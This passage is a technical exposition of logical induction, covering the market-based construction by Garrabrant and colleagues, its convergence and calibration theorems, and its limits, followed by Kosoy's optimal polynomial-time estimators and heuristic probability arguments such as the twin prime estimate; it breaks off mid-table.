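A trader might buy four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sell three of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sell one of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. Once the deductive process has released "1+1=2", the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the "1+1≠2" shares. It is $1.53 ahead in plausible worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is false and 53 cents ahead where it is true.

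That is a good trade, but it counts as exploitation only if the trader can keep making such trades. Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 100. The trader's worst possible loss is $49.50, on day 99. From day 100 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so after n days the trader is n/2 dollars ahead. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while its losses stay bounded.

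A trader that buys one share a day at 50 cents in a sentence that PA never decides does not exploit the market, because after n days it is n/2 dollars ahead in some plausible worlds but n/2 dollars behind in others. A trader that buys 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 also fails to exploit the market, even if it sells every batch at a profit, because the amount it risks keeps growing.

Traders can also profit from shares of sentences that are never proved, and so never pay out $1, as Garrabrant and colleagues show with a case of arbitrage. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. At first there may be plausible worlds in which both sentences are false and the shares are worthless. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so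 the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market.

A trader can exploit the market without a guaranteed profit. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence starts at 50 cents and halves every day. A trader that buys one share a day spends less than $1 in total, but after n days it is more than n − 1 dollars ahead in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true. This counts as exploitation even if the sentence is false of the natural numbers.

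### The criterion

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) states the condition as no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk being able to make unbounded profit. His example of a sentence the market could price is the claim that another program will cooperate, when no proof either way is available yet.

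Garrabrant and colleagues' main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. This is far from obvious, because there are infinitely many traders, and together they cover every pattern that a polynomial-time program could look for.

The theorem depends on limiting the traders' computing time. With unlimited time, a trader could run the market's own program, see the coming prices, and bet on sentences that refer to them. So a logical inductor needs more computing time than the traders it must withstand. Similarly, Svozil (2026) proves in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* that for any computable asset price path that moves at every step, some computable trader profits at every step.

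### Why orders must vary continuously with prices

Conversely, Svozil proves that for any computable trader that outputs exact positions, there is a computable price path on which it never makes a profit. The price falls whenever the trader has bought and rises whenever it has sold short. For example, a trader that holds one share, then shorts one share, then holds no position might face prices of 100, 90, 99 and 108.9, losing 10, then 9, then nothing.

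A logically uncertain reasoner cannot copy this method directly, because a trader in a logical market responds to the current price, whereas Svozil's trader commits before the next price appears. The reasoner therefore has to find a price that is still safe after the trader has reacted to it. This makes the problem circular, since the price must account for orders that themselves depend on the price.

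If a trader's order can jump as the price changes, there may be no safe price. Consider a trader that buys one share of φ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. At 49 cents it buys and gains 51 cents if φ is true, while at 50 cents it sells and gains 50 cents if φ is false. A reasoner that doesn't know whether φ is true cannot rule out a substantial gain for the trader at any price.

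Now suppose the order changes gradually with the price. The trader buys one share at 45 cents or below, half a share at 47.5 cents and none at 50 cents, and it sells one share at 55 cents or above. The 50-cent price is safe because the trader neither buys nor sells there. In general, if a continuous trader buys φ at one price and sells it at another, it does neither at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every order size to be a continuous function of the prices. A trader may build its formulas from prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and dividing by a quantity that is at least 1. All these operations are continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude ordinary division because 1/x has no finite value at x = 0.

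The restriction limits a trader only slightly. The trader in effect responds to prices with finite precision, but the interval over which it switches from buying to selling can be arbitrarily narrow. The restriction also allows a logical inductor to price sentences about its own prices.

### Prices that one trader cannot beat

The algorithm has three parts, which Garrabrant and colleagues call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. MarketMaker takes a single strategy for day n and the prices from earlier days, and finds new prices at which the strategy gains almost nothing.

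The strategy refers to only finitely many sentences, say k of them. Possible prices for these sentences form a k-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Define a rule that moves each point of the cube by adjusting every price as follows:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price of φ + number of φ-shares the trader orders at the old prices)).

Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the rule is continuous and never leads out of the cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. At a fixed point, one of the following must hold for each sentence:

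- The trader orders no shares.
- The trader buys, and the price is already $1. It pays a dollar for something worth at most a dollar.
- The trader sells, and the price is already 0. It receives nothing for something that may cost it a dollar.

None of these can produce a profit in any world. The fixed point is 50 cents for the trader that switches gradually from buying to selling. A trader that always buys one share of φ pushes the price up to $1.

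When φ is priced at 50 cents and ¬¬φ at 70, the trader that compares them orders 0.2 shares of φ and −0.2 shares of ¬¬φ, so the rule changes the prices to 70 and 50. The rule always swaps the two prices, so its fixed points are exactly the pairs of equal prices. This trader forces the two prices to agree, but other traders determine their common value.

A fixed point may have irrational coordinates, which cannot be written as fractions. MarketMaker therefore accepts any rational prices at which the trader's gain is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Such prices exist because the gain is zero or less at the fixed point and varies continuously around it. To find them, MarketMaker goes through the possible belief states one by one, computes the trader's gain under every assignment of true and false to the k sentences, and stops at the first belief state that meets the bound. The gains over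 all days then add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so the trader does not exploit the market.

### Capping each trader's losses

Prices that keep one trader from profiting may let another profit. When a trader that always buys φ pushes the price up to $1, a second trader can sell φ at no risk and gain a dollar per share in every world where φ is false. Svozil makes the same point about asset prices, where a permanent buyer and a permanent short seller cannot both lose on the same price move. The reasoner therefore has to guard against all traders at once, and the natural way is to add up their orders and pass the total to MarketMaker.

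But if the traders' orders were simply added together, one trader's losses could offset another's gains in the total. Suppose one trader buys a share of "1+1=2" every day and another sells one. Their orders sum to zero, so every price is a fixed point, and MarketMaker could leave the price at 50 cents forever. The buyer would then exploit the market, while the seller lost as much as the buyer gained.

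Budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a budget of b dollars. Each day, it calculates how much of the budget the trader has left in every plausible world, counting the value of its past trades. It then scales down the day's orders just enough that the trader cannot overspend in any of those worlds. If the trader's original orders would already have lost b dollars or more on an earlier day, in some world plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all its further orders.

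For example, a trader with a budget of $2 that tries to buy ten shares at 40 cents could lose $4, so Budgeter cuts the order to five shares and allows no trades after that day. With a budget of $5, the same trader buys all ten shares and has $1 left in the worlds where the sentence is false. If the deductive process then releases the sentence, the worlds where it is false are no longer plausible, and the trader has $11 in every world that remains.

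Budgeter is the only part of the construction that uses the deductive process, since MarketMaker limits the trader's gain in every world, including those that proofs have ruled out. A new proof can change prices by ruling out worlds. Budgeter then stops counting the losses a trader would have had in those worlds, so a trader who bet on the proved sentence may be able to place larger orders. Budgeter still counts the losses of a trader who bet against the sentence, because those losses occur in the worlds that remain.

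The scaling factor depends on the day's prices, but Budgeter can express it using only the permitted operations, so a capped trader still responds continuously to prices. By definition, a trader that exploits the market has a limit on its losses, so Budgeter never alters its orders if the budget is above that limit.

### Combining all the traders

TradingFirm needs a list of every efficiently computable trader, but no program can decide in general which programs run in polynomial time. It therefore pairs every program with every polynomial and treats each pair as a trader. On day n, it runs the pair's program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, that trader does nothing for the day. The list may contain many duplicates and useless traders, but it includes every efficiently computable one.

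On day n, the firm uses the first n traders on the list. Because the budget an exploiting trader will need is unknown, the firm runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget and multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. There are infinitely many copies, but the firm can compute a budget so large that none of these traders could have spent it by day n. Copies of the same trader with larger budgets all place identical orders before this scaling, so the firm can add them up in a single step.

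The weights keep the firm's total risk small. A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars, so the weighted losses of all copies together come to at most

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = 2 dollars.

Suppose the tenth trader on the list exploits the market and never loses as much as $5. Its copy with a $5 budget has a weight of 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1/33,000. When that copy is a million dollars ahead in some plausible world, it contributes about $30 to the firm, and all the other copies together cost the firm at most $2. The trader's gains have no upper limit, so the firm's gains have none either. The firm leaves out the tenth trader's trades from the first nine days, but this changes the trader's total by only a fixed amount.

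The weights and budgets also handle the two traders that bet on "1+1=2", one buying and one selling. As the seller's losses grow, Budgeter shuts down its copies one after another. The buyer's copies with large enough budgets keep trading until the proof appears, and after that they are never shut down. The firm's total order eventually becomes a purchase, and MarketMaker has to raise the price close to $1.

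### The complete algorithm

Each day's beliefs now take two steps:

1. TradingFirm uses the prices from earlier days to write a single combined strategy for day n.
2. MarketMaker finds prices at which this strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, and these become the reasoner's probabilities for day n.

The proof that this works is short. If any efficiently computable trader exploited these prices, TradingFirm would exploit them too. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1, so no such trader exists. The firm doesn't have to appear on its own list of traders because it takes longer than polynomial time to run, as Oscar Cunningham points out in the discussion under Yuan's article.

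The algorithm contains no rules of arithmetic. With a theorem prover for PA as its deductive process, it receives only statements about numbered atoms, such as "92305 or 19666 is true". Connecting it to a prover for set theory would produce beliefs about sets. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the atoms could also be bits from a webcam, and the same method would then learn to predict the picture. They credit Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) with a similar use of betting markets as a learning method.

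This generality makes it hard to see why the algorithm holds a particular belief. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the algorithm's way of updating is not very transparent.

### Running time and speed of learning

The worst bottleneck is probably MarketMaker's search for prices. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist but gives no method for finding them, so the algorithm tries every belief state in turn. For a strategy that refers to 100 sentences, prices in steps of 10 cents already give 11¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁰⁴. The permitted gain also halves every day, which generally calls for finer steps. A program could check a given set of prices much faster than the original proof does, by finding the trader's most favourable world one sentence at a time, but there is no similarly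 obvious way to shorten the search. Budgeter is also slow, because it has to go through the truth assignments that fit everything proved so far.

Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers. They aimed for clear proofs instead of speed, and describe the running time as "abysmal". They limited traders to polynomial time mainly for mathematical convenience. The same construction would work with linear-time traders, giving a faster inductor that misses more patterns.

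They also expect a trade-off between the time an inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days its prices take to settle. Nobody had worked out the form of this trade-off when they published the algorithm, but they did prove one limit that applies to every logical inductor over a theory such as PA. Suppose a computable function f gave a deadline for each sentence, so that if φ is provable, its price stays above 1 − ε on every day after f(φ, ε). A program could then decide whether any given φ is provable by running two searches side by side:

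1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "yes".
2. Look for a day and a tolerance ε such that the deadline f(φ, ε) has passed and the price is still 1 − ε or lower. If one turns up, answer "no".

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ isn't provable, its price tends to a limit below 1 (another consequence of the criterion), so the second search succeeds. The program would therefore decide provability in PA, which no program can do, so no computable deadline exists.

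The objection to probabilities that a computer can only approach in the limit therefore also applies to logical inductors. There is no general way to tell how long to wait before trusting the price of a single sentence. Any advantage over earlier methods has to come from how an inductor prices long sequences of related sentences.

A practical version would have to be less general. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow subject and a fixed collection of constant-time and linear-time traders, then replacing the exhaustive search with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves the prices in small steps. They left open the empirical question of whether the resulting program would learn to respect logical patterns.

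## Calibration, timeliness and the limits of logical inductors

The logical induction criterion requires only that no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking a fixed sum. Garrabrant and colleagues derive dozens of theorems from it, many in the same way. They suppose that the prices have some lasting fault, describe a trader that would profit from it, and conclude that a logical inductor can't have that fault. The fault has to be lasting because the trader needs endless opportunities to profit from it. The theorems therefore allow a logical inductor to take any finite number of days to correct a mistake.

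The theorems below are about a logical inductor over PA, on the assumption that PA is consistent.

### Where the prices end up

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. Suppose instead that the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, for a gain of at least 20 cents a swing. It never owns more than one share, so it can never be more than 40 cents down, and its gains have no ceiling. (In the full proof the trader buys and sells gradually as the price moves, because orders have to vary continuously with prices.)

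The limits are also coherent. Write P∞(φ) for the limit of φ's price. Three facts suffice, by a result of Gaifman's from 1964:

- If PA proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1. If the price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining 10 cents each time without risk.
- If PA refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0. Otherwise a trader could sell a share every day after the refutation.
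- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ). If φ and ψ settled at 30 cents each and "φ or ψ" at 50, a trader could sell one share of each sentence, buy one of "φ or ψ", and keep 10 cents. What it owes and what it owns cancel out in every plausible world.

A logical inductor's limiting prices therefore form a probability distribution over all the complete, consistent theories that extend PA. This depends on valuing a trader's shares in plausible worlds. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, a market that paid out only on proof would be a market in provability. If PA proves neither φ nor ¬φ, shares in both would be worthless in such a market, whereas a logical inductor's prices for the two sum to 1 in the limit.

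Sentences that PA leaves undecided do not get probability 0 or 1 in the limit either. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. If PA does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0, and if PA does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1. If the price of an unrefuted sentence fell towards 0, a trader could exploit the market by buying one more share each time the price halved, spending less than $1 in total.

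A stronger version gives a lower bound on P∞(φ) when PA does not refute φ. The bound is C·2^(−κ), where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ and C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. Another version covers theories with infinitely many axioms, such as the standard axioms of set theory. An inductor over pure logic gives all the axioms together a positive probability, provided they are consistent and a computer can enumerate them. A reasoner that gave each axiom an independent probability of one half would give all of them together probability 0.

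Non-dogmatism makes it possible to learn from data. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues extend the language with symbols that the axioms never mention, and use them to represent a string of observed bits. The limiting prices then assign every finite string at least a constant fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's ideal predictor assigns it.

### Patterns ahead of proofs

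A reasoner can easily get the theorems right in the limit by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing that to 1 when a proof of the sentence appears. But it would never anticipate which sentences will be proved, and Garrabrant and colleagues regard such anticipation as the main benefit of logical induction.

Their example is a program, prg, that takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. It always outputs 0, 1 or 2. PA proves the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" for each particular n, but it cannot prove that this holds for every n. Writing down the sentence for a given n takes almost no time, even if running prg on n would take longer than the age of the universe.

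The provability induction theorem states that Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 for any sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time. So from some day on, the inductor is nearly certain of the nth sentence by day n, however much later the proof arrives. If the price of φₙ on day n were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one such share, wait for the proof, and then repeat the process. It would never risk more than 90 cents, and each round would earn it more than 10 cents. This would count as exploiting the inductor, because the definition of exploitation sets no limit on how long the trader waits for its profits.

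Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy's response to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

Comparing sentence n with day n is arbitrary and matters little. The sequence φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, … is also easy to write out, so the inductor eventually prices sentence n² correctly by day n too. The inductor also doesn't delay corrections that it will make anyway. If every φₙ trades at 70 cents or more at some point, then for large enough n its price is already at least about 70 cents on day n. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying on day n and selling at the later price, without waiting for a proof.

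An inductor also learns how sentences constrain one another. Even if it cannot predict which of the three values prg(n) takes, the sum of its day-n prices for "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" approaches $1 as n grows. If the prices summed to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.10 and eventually owe exactly $1. The same holds for any linear relation between truth values that a program can write out in polynomial time. Given groups of seven sentences of which exactly three are true, the inductor learns to make each group's prices sum to about $3, long before its prices identify the three true sentences.

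### Digits that nobody can predict

If the sentences follow no pattern that a polynomial-time trader could use, a good reasoner should fall back on frequencies and give "this digit of pi is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

Stating this exactly requires a definition of "no usable pattern". A selection rule is a polynomial-time rule that gives each n a weight between 0 and 1. The weight may vary continuously with the prices up to day n, and the weights must sum to infinity. A sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that PA decides is pseudorandom with frequency p if, under every selection rule, the weighted share of true sentences tends to p, so that no rule can pick out a subsequence that is true more often than the rest. If a program can write out such a sequence in polynomial time, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

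Suppose p is 10% and the price drops below 7 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy on those days. Its purchases are a selection rule, so in the long run a tenth of the shares it buys pay $1. It therefore pays less than 7 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average. To limit its risk, it holds at most one share in total across sentences whose answers are not yet known. Provability induction is the special case in which p is 1.

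A logical inductor treats a digit of pi as random only if the digit is very remote. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader could compute the answer, and on day n the inductor would price "the nth digit of pi is a 7" near 0 or near 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which soon outgrows any tower of powers of fixed height. The inductor prices "this digit is a 7" at about 10% on day n and moves to 0 or 1 once the digit is known. The 10% price assumes that the remote digits are pseudorandom, which nobody has proved.

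### What the calibration theorems promise

The calibration theorem concerns a sequence of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time and that PA decides one way or the other. Choose an interval from a to b. Give φₙ weight 0 if its price on day n lies outside the interval and weight 1 if the price lies well inside, with a gradual transition near the edges. Provided the weights sum to infinity:

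- If the weighted share of true sentences converges, its limit lies between a and b.
- If it doesn't converge, it still comes back, infinitely often and as closely as one likes, to some value between a and b.

If a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 80% to infinitely many sentences in a sequence, and the fraction of those sentences that are true converges to a limit, that limit is about 80%.

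A reasoner can easily fake calibration. If only 70 of the 100 claims it prices at 80% are true, it can add 50 claims that it knows are true and price those at 80% too. Now 120 of 150 are true, or 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, which they call recurring unbiasedness. Under any selection rule, the weighted average of price minus truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) gets arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. The average over the 50 added claims alone is −0.2. A reasoner that kept adding such claims forever would violate the theorem if a polynomial-time rule could identify them.

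A trader can profit from a lasting bias. Suppose the prices under some rule were on average 5 cents too low from some day on. The trader could buy a single share in tiny fractions, spread over a stretch of the sequence much longer than everything before it. It would then wait for all the answers and start again with a longer stretch, earning roughly 5 cents a round.

But the trader needs the error to keep the same sign, and for some sequences it doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a sequence from clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, in which every sentence of the kth cluster says that the digit of pi at position Ack(k, k) is even. If nobody can predict those digits, 50% is the right price for each sentence, and an extension of the pseudorandomness theorem shows that an inductor's prices converge to it. But each new cluster makes up about 90% of the sequence so far.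 After a true cluster, more than 90% of the sentences priced at 50% have been true, and after a false one, fewer than 10%. The inductor looks well calibrated only when the running fraction of true sentences passes through one half. It looks miscalibrated the rest of the time because the test counts every copy of the same guess as a separate guess.

The bias converges to 0 without any assumption about frequencies if the answers arrive quickly enough. The selection rule must give weight only to sentences numbered f(1), f(2), f(3), …, for a suitable increasing function f, and a computer must be able to decide each selected sentence in time proportional to the number of the next one. This condition is severe when answers come late. If deciding sentence m takes 2ᵐ steps, the rule could select sentences 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, but the number of the next sentence would have 19,729 digits, and the theorem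 gives no guarantee about the sentences in between.

### Is this good reasoning?

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they or earlier writers wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten more turned out to follow, including coherence in the limit, calibration and non-dogmatism. They take this as evidence that their no-exploitation criterion captures a portion of good reasoning, much as the Dutch book argument supports ordinary probability theory. They acknowledge ample room to disagree about properties that hold only in the limit or with slowly vanishing errors. Most of the ten are of this kind, so their number is weaker support for the criterion than it first appears.

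A theorem in "Logical Induction" shows how little the criterion requires at any given time. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days still leaves a logical inductor. The paper gives the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23, and the same could be done on each of the first trillion days. Any finite record of prices, however inaccurate, is therefore the start of some logical inductor, so nobody could ever show by observation that a reasoner fails the criterion.

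The algorithm in "Logical Induction" guarantees more than the logical induction criterion requires, because its construction limits how much each trader can win. The trader that buys underpriced theorems needs a budget of $1. If it is tenth on the list, the copy with that budget has a weight of 2⁻¹¹. The trading firm gains at most $1 overall and its other copies together lose at most $2, so this copy can win no more than $3 × 2¹¹, or $6,144. If each purchase gains at least 10 cents, the algorithm can underprice theorems for this trader at most 61,440 times. For trader number 1,000, the limit on winnings is a dollar amount with 302 digits.

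Limiting the number of mistakes does not limit how long it takes to stop making them. If the proof about input n arrives on day 2ⁿ, the trader collects on its fourth purchase on day 65,536 and on its fifth on day 2^65,536. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and that cleverer ones would profit sooner. However, even with cleverer traders, no general deadline for when to trust a price is computable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task and sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

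The reply to the objection about computation is that logical induction was never meant for practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff's theory, which no computer can carry out but whose central idea is common in practical statistics. The analogy expresses a reasonable hope, but it doesn't show that an approximation requiring less computation would keep any of the properties above, all of which depend on including every polynomial-time trader. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* also describes as a quirk that a trader's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of all the others, when the market itself could have worked out such connections, but the trader that compares φ with ¬¬φ relies on being able to place such orders.

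Inductors also fail Gaifman's condition, under which enough confirming instances make a law certain. As with Demski's prior, the consistency of PA is an example. By provability induction, as n grows, the inductor becomes nearly sure by day n that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. But by non-dogmatism, the probability it assigns to the law that no number at all codes such a proof tends to a limit below 1. The theorems don't determine that limit's value. Garrabrant and colleagues respond that no computable reasoner can combine Gaifman's condition with coherence in the limit. Even so, the inductor ends up less confident in some true laws than most mathematicians are.

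The impossibility result means that no computable algorithm could do better on this point, but it does not explain why a logical inductor cannot be directed toward particular questions. Nobody can make it concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for example, and it cannot account for the time and effort that thinking takes, as Savage had wanted. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program might direct the computing effort and consult a partly trained inductor about which other facts are relevant, but they call the idea purely speculative.

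*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from belief to choice. It requires an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow those whose predictions of high reward prove correct. The testing requirement again sets no deadline for testing any particular hypothesis.

Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak success on the problem of old evidence, which had prompted Garber's proposal. An inductor keeps finding new patterns in facts it already has, so an old fact can come to support a new idea. But it finds its "theories" by going through all polynomial-time methods of detecting patterns, which explains little about how Einstein arrived at his theories.

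The theorems are least useful for a single sentence. A claim such as "prg(32) = 17" belongs to many sequences, including "prg(n) = 17" for each n and "prg(32) = n" for each n. The inductor eventually assigns sensible probabilities to the sentences in each one, but this may happen only after it has passed the sentence in question. Levine (2026) calls logical induction "one answer" to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor refuted, but it is a very incomplete answer for an individual statement.

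Garrabrant and colleagues open their 2016 paper with a case of this sort. After Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, and they asked how much evidence the bound provides. Their theorems imply that the probability an inductor assigns to the conjecture converges to 1 if PA proves it, to 0 if PA refutes it, and to something in between if PA does neither, but the criterion allows any probability on the day after Zhang's proof.

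## Estimates under a time limit and heuristic arguments

A logical inductor corrects its prices eventually, but nobody can compute how long that will take. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet that leaves only a moment to think. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. Testing it properly is too much for mental arithmetic. But about 6% of numbers that size are prime, and 2, 3 and 5 don't divide this one. Ruling out those divisors multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, which brings it to about 22%. The bet is worth taking at anything above one chance in eleven. (It would have lost, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

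The 22% estimate is good if no equally quick method does better on numbers like this one. Kosoy bases a definition on this idea.

### The smallest error for the time allowed

For any single yes-or-no question, either "always print 1" or "always print 0" is an instant and perfect program. Kosoy therefore scores an estimator on a whole class of questions. A class consists of a function f, which gives the true answer f(x) to each question x (1 for yes, 0 for no), and a probability distribution over questions for each size k. An estimator P has to run in time polynomial in k. Its error at size k is the average, over questions x drawn from the distribution for k, of

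(P(k, x) − f(x))².

P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

error of P at size k ≤ error of Q at size k + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other such power. Kosoy also studies versions with other bounds on ε.

When estimates are scored by squared error, an estimator that cannot tell certain questions apart does best by giving each one a probability equal to the fraction whose answer is yes. If that fraction is 30%, answering 0.3 to all of them gives an average squared error of 0.21, while 0.5 gives 0.25 and 0 gives 0.30.

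Kosoy proves that optimal estimators are calibrated under some technical conditions. A calibrated estimator isn't necessarily optimal, however. Giving every number near 7.6 million a 6% chance of being prime is well calibrated, with an average squared error of about 0.056. Giving even numbers 0% and odd numbers 12% is also well calibrated, but it reduces the error to about 0.053, so an optimal estimator has to distinguish even numbers from odd ones.

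More generally, an optimal estimator's mistakes are almost uncorrelated with anything a fast program can compute. Let S be the output of such a program, and let c be the average of (P − f)·S. Replacing P by P − tS changes the error by −2tc + t²·(average of S²). If c is not 0, a small t with the same sign as c makes this change negative, so the new estimator has a smaller error than P.

Sometimes the best estimate a fast program can give is the same for every question. Take a one-way function g, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and suppose that it never gives two inputs the same output. The program receives g(x) and a second string y, and must estimate the probability that x has an odd number of 1s in the places where y has a 1. If x is 1011 and y is 0110, for example, x has one 1 in the second and third places, so the answer is yes. The answer is always fixed, because g(x) determines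 x. But a fast program that did noticeably better than chance could be used to reverse g, so answering 1/2 every time is optimal. This example assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved.

Kosoy also estimates the conditional probability of L given M by dividing an estimate for "L and M" by an estimate for M, which works provided the estimates for M don't get too close to 0. If M is hard enough to refute, fast estimators must nearly agree on this value even for questions where M is false. The bettor who considered the wrong parity of a digit of pi needed probabilities of this kind, under which an impossible supposition doesn't imply everything.

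### When an optimal estimator exists

Showing that a particular estimator is optimal usually requires proving that no fast program can beat it, and such proofs are rare. Kosoy's general existence theorems use a weaker standard of optimality, with a second parameter for the time available.

The first theorem covers every class of questions but allows the estimator to take advice, a short string that may depend on the size and the time limit but not on the question. The advice is the best program below a certain length, and the estimator runs it. Finding that program is the hard part, and for some classes no computer could do it. The theorem also shows only that the excess error is small on a weighted average over time limits. The weights are so spread out that the estimator may do badly at every time limit up to any fixed power of k.

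The second theorem keeps the weak standard but can do without advice. It applies when a fast program can make up questions together with answers that are right on average. The parity questions have this property, since one can choose x first and compute g(x) from it. The estimator then works as follows:

1. Make up a batch of questions with answers.
2. Run every program below a certain length on the batch, for the time allowed.
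3. Pick the program with the smallest total squared error and run it on the real question.

Some classes have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose there is only one question at each size k, such as whether the digit of pi at position Ack(k, k) is even. "Always print 1" and "always print 0" are both allowed as competing estimators, and one of them is exactly right at each k. An optimal estimator would have to match the better of the two at every size, so it would have to predict the parity of nearly every one of these digits. If no fast program can do this, the class has no optimal estimator. A logical inductor assigns these sentences a probability of 50% if the digits are pseudorandom, which seems more sensible. Under Kosoy's standard, an intermediate probability can be optimal only if there are many questions at each size.

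The number plate example doesn't strictly fit the theory either, as Kosoy acknowledges. Programs can test primality in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator would have to be nearly certain whether a large number is prime. The example needs a tighter limit on computation.

### Scoring methods instead of sentences

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, adopts the same average scoring and asks what it implies for mathematicians' confidence in conjectures. A "plausibility function" assigns each question in a class a number between 0 and 1, which expresses the odds at which an agent would bet. Functions are ranked by expected score, and a rational agent uses the best one it can compute within its resource limits. Worst-case scoring would be useless, because assigning 1/2 to every question would score best unless some program within those limits solved the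 problem exactly.

MacFie limits the theory to questions that an algorithm can settle, since a bet on an undecidable sentence may never pay. This is a problem for a prediction by Doron Zeilberger, who in 1993 imagined a paper of about 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. The bet has no outcome if no proof or refutation exists, and if one does exist, a function can have the right answer built in. A probability between 0 and 1 makes sense only as the output of a general method, and its merit depends on the class of questions in which one places the conjecture. MacFie concludes that such probabilities would be partly subjective. This seems right, and it applies equally to Kosoy's estimators.

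An average also offers little protection against an opponent who chooses the questions. MacFie cites a 2007 result about deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, a polynomial-time trader can repeatedly gain more than some fixed amount from any prices computed in polynomial time. Logical inductors resist polynomial-time traders by computing for longer than the traders do.

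### Presuming independence

Mathematicians do form opinions about single conjectures, often without any class of similar questions. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe a common way of doing it. If nothing is known about how two events are related, multiply their probabilities, and revise the result if a connection turns up. Their main example, which they take from a 2012 blog post by Terence Tao, is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs n and n + 2 are both prime:

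1. Treat "n is prime" as having probability 1/ln n. For large n, the probability for n + 2 is almost the same.
2. In the absence of any known connection, give "both are prime" the probability 1/(ln n)².
3. Add these up for all n up to N. The expected number of pairs is at least roughly N/(ln N)², which grows without limit.
4. Treat different pairs as independent too. Infinitely many of them then occur with probability 1.

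Between 10,000 and 10,100, this predicts about 1.2 pairs. But n and n + 2 are connected. If n is odd, so is n + 2, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Other divisors give smaller corrections, which compare the chance that a prime divides neither number with the chance that independence would suggest:

| Divisor | Chance if independent | Actual chance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 |
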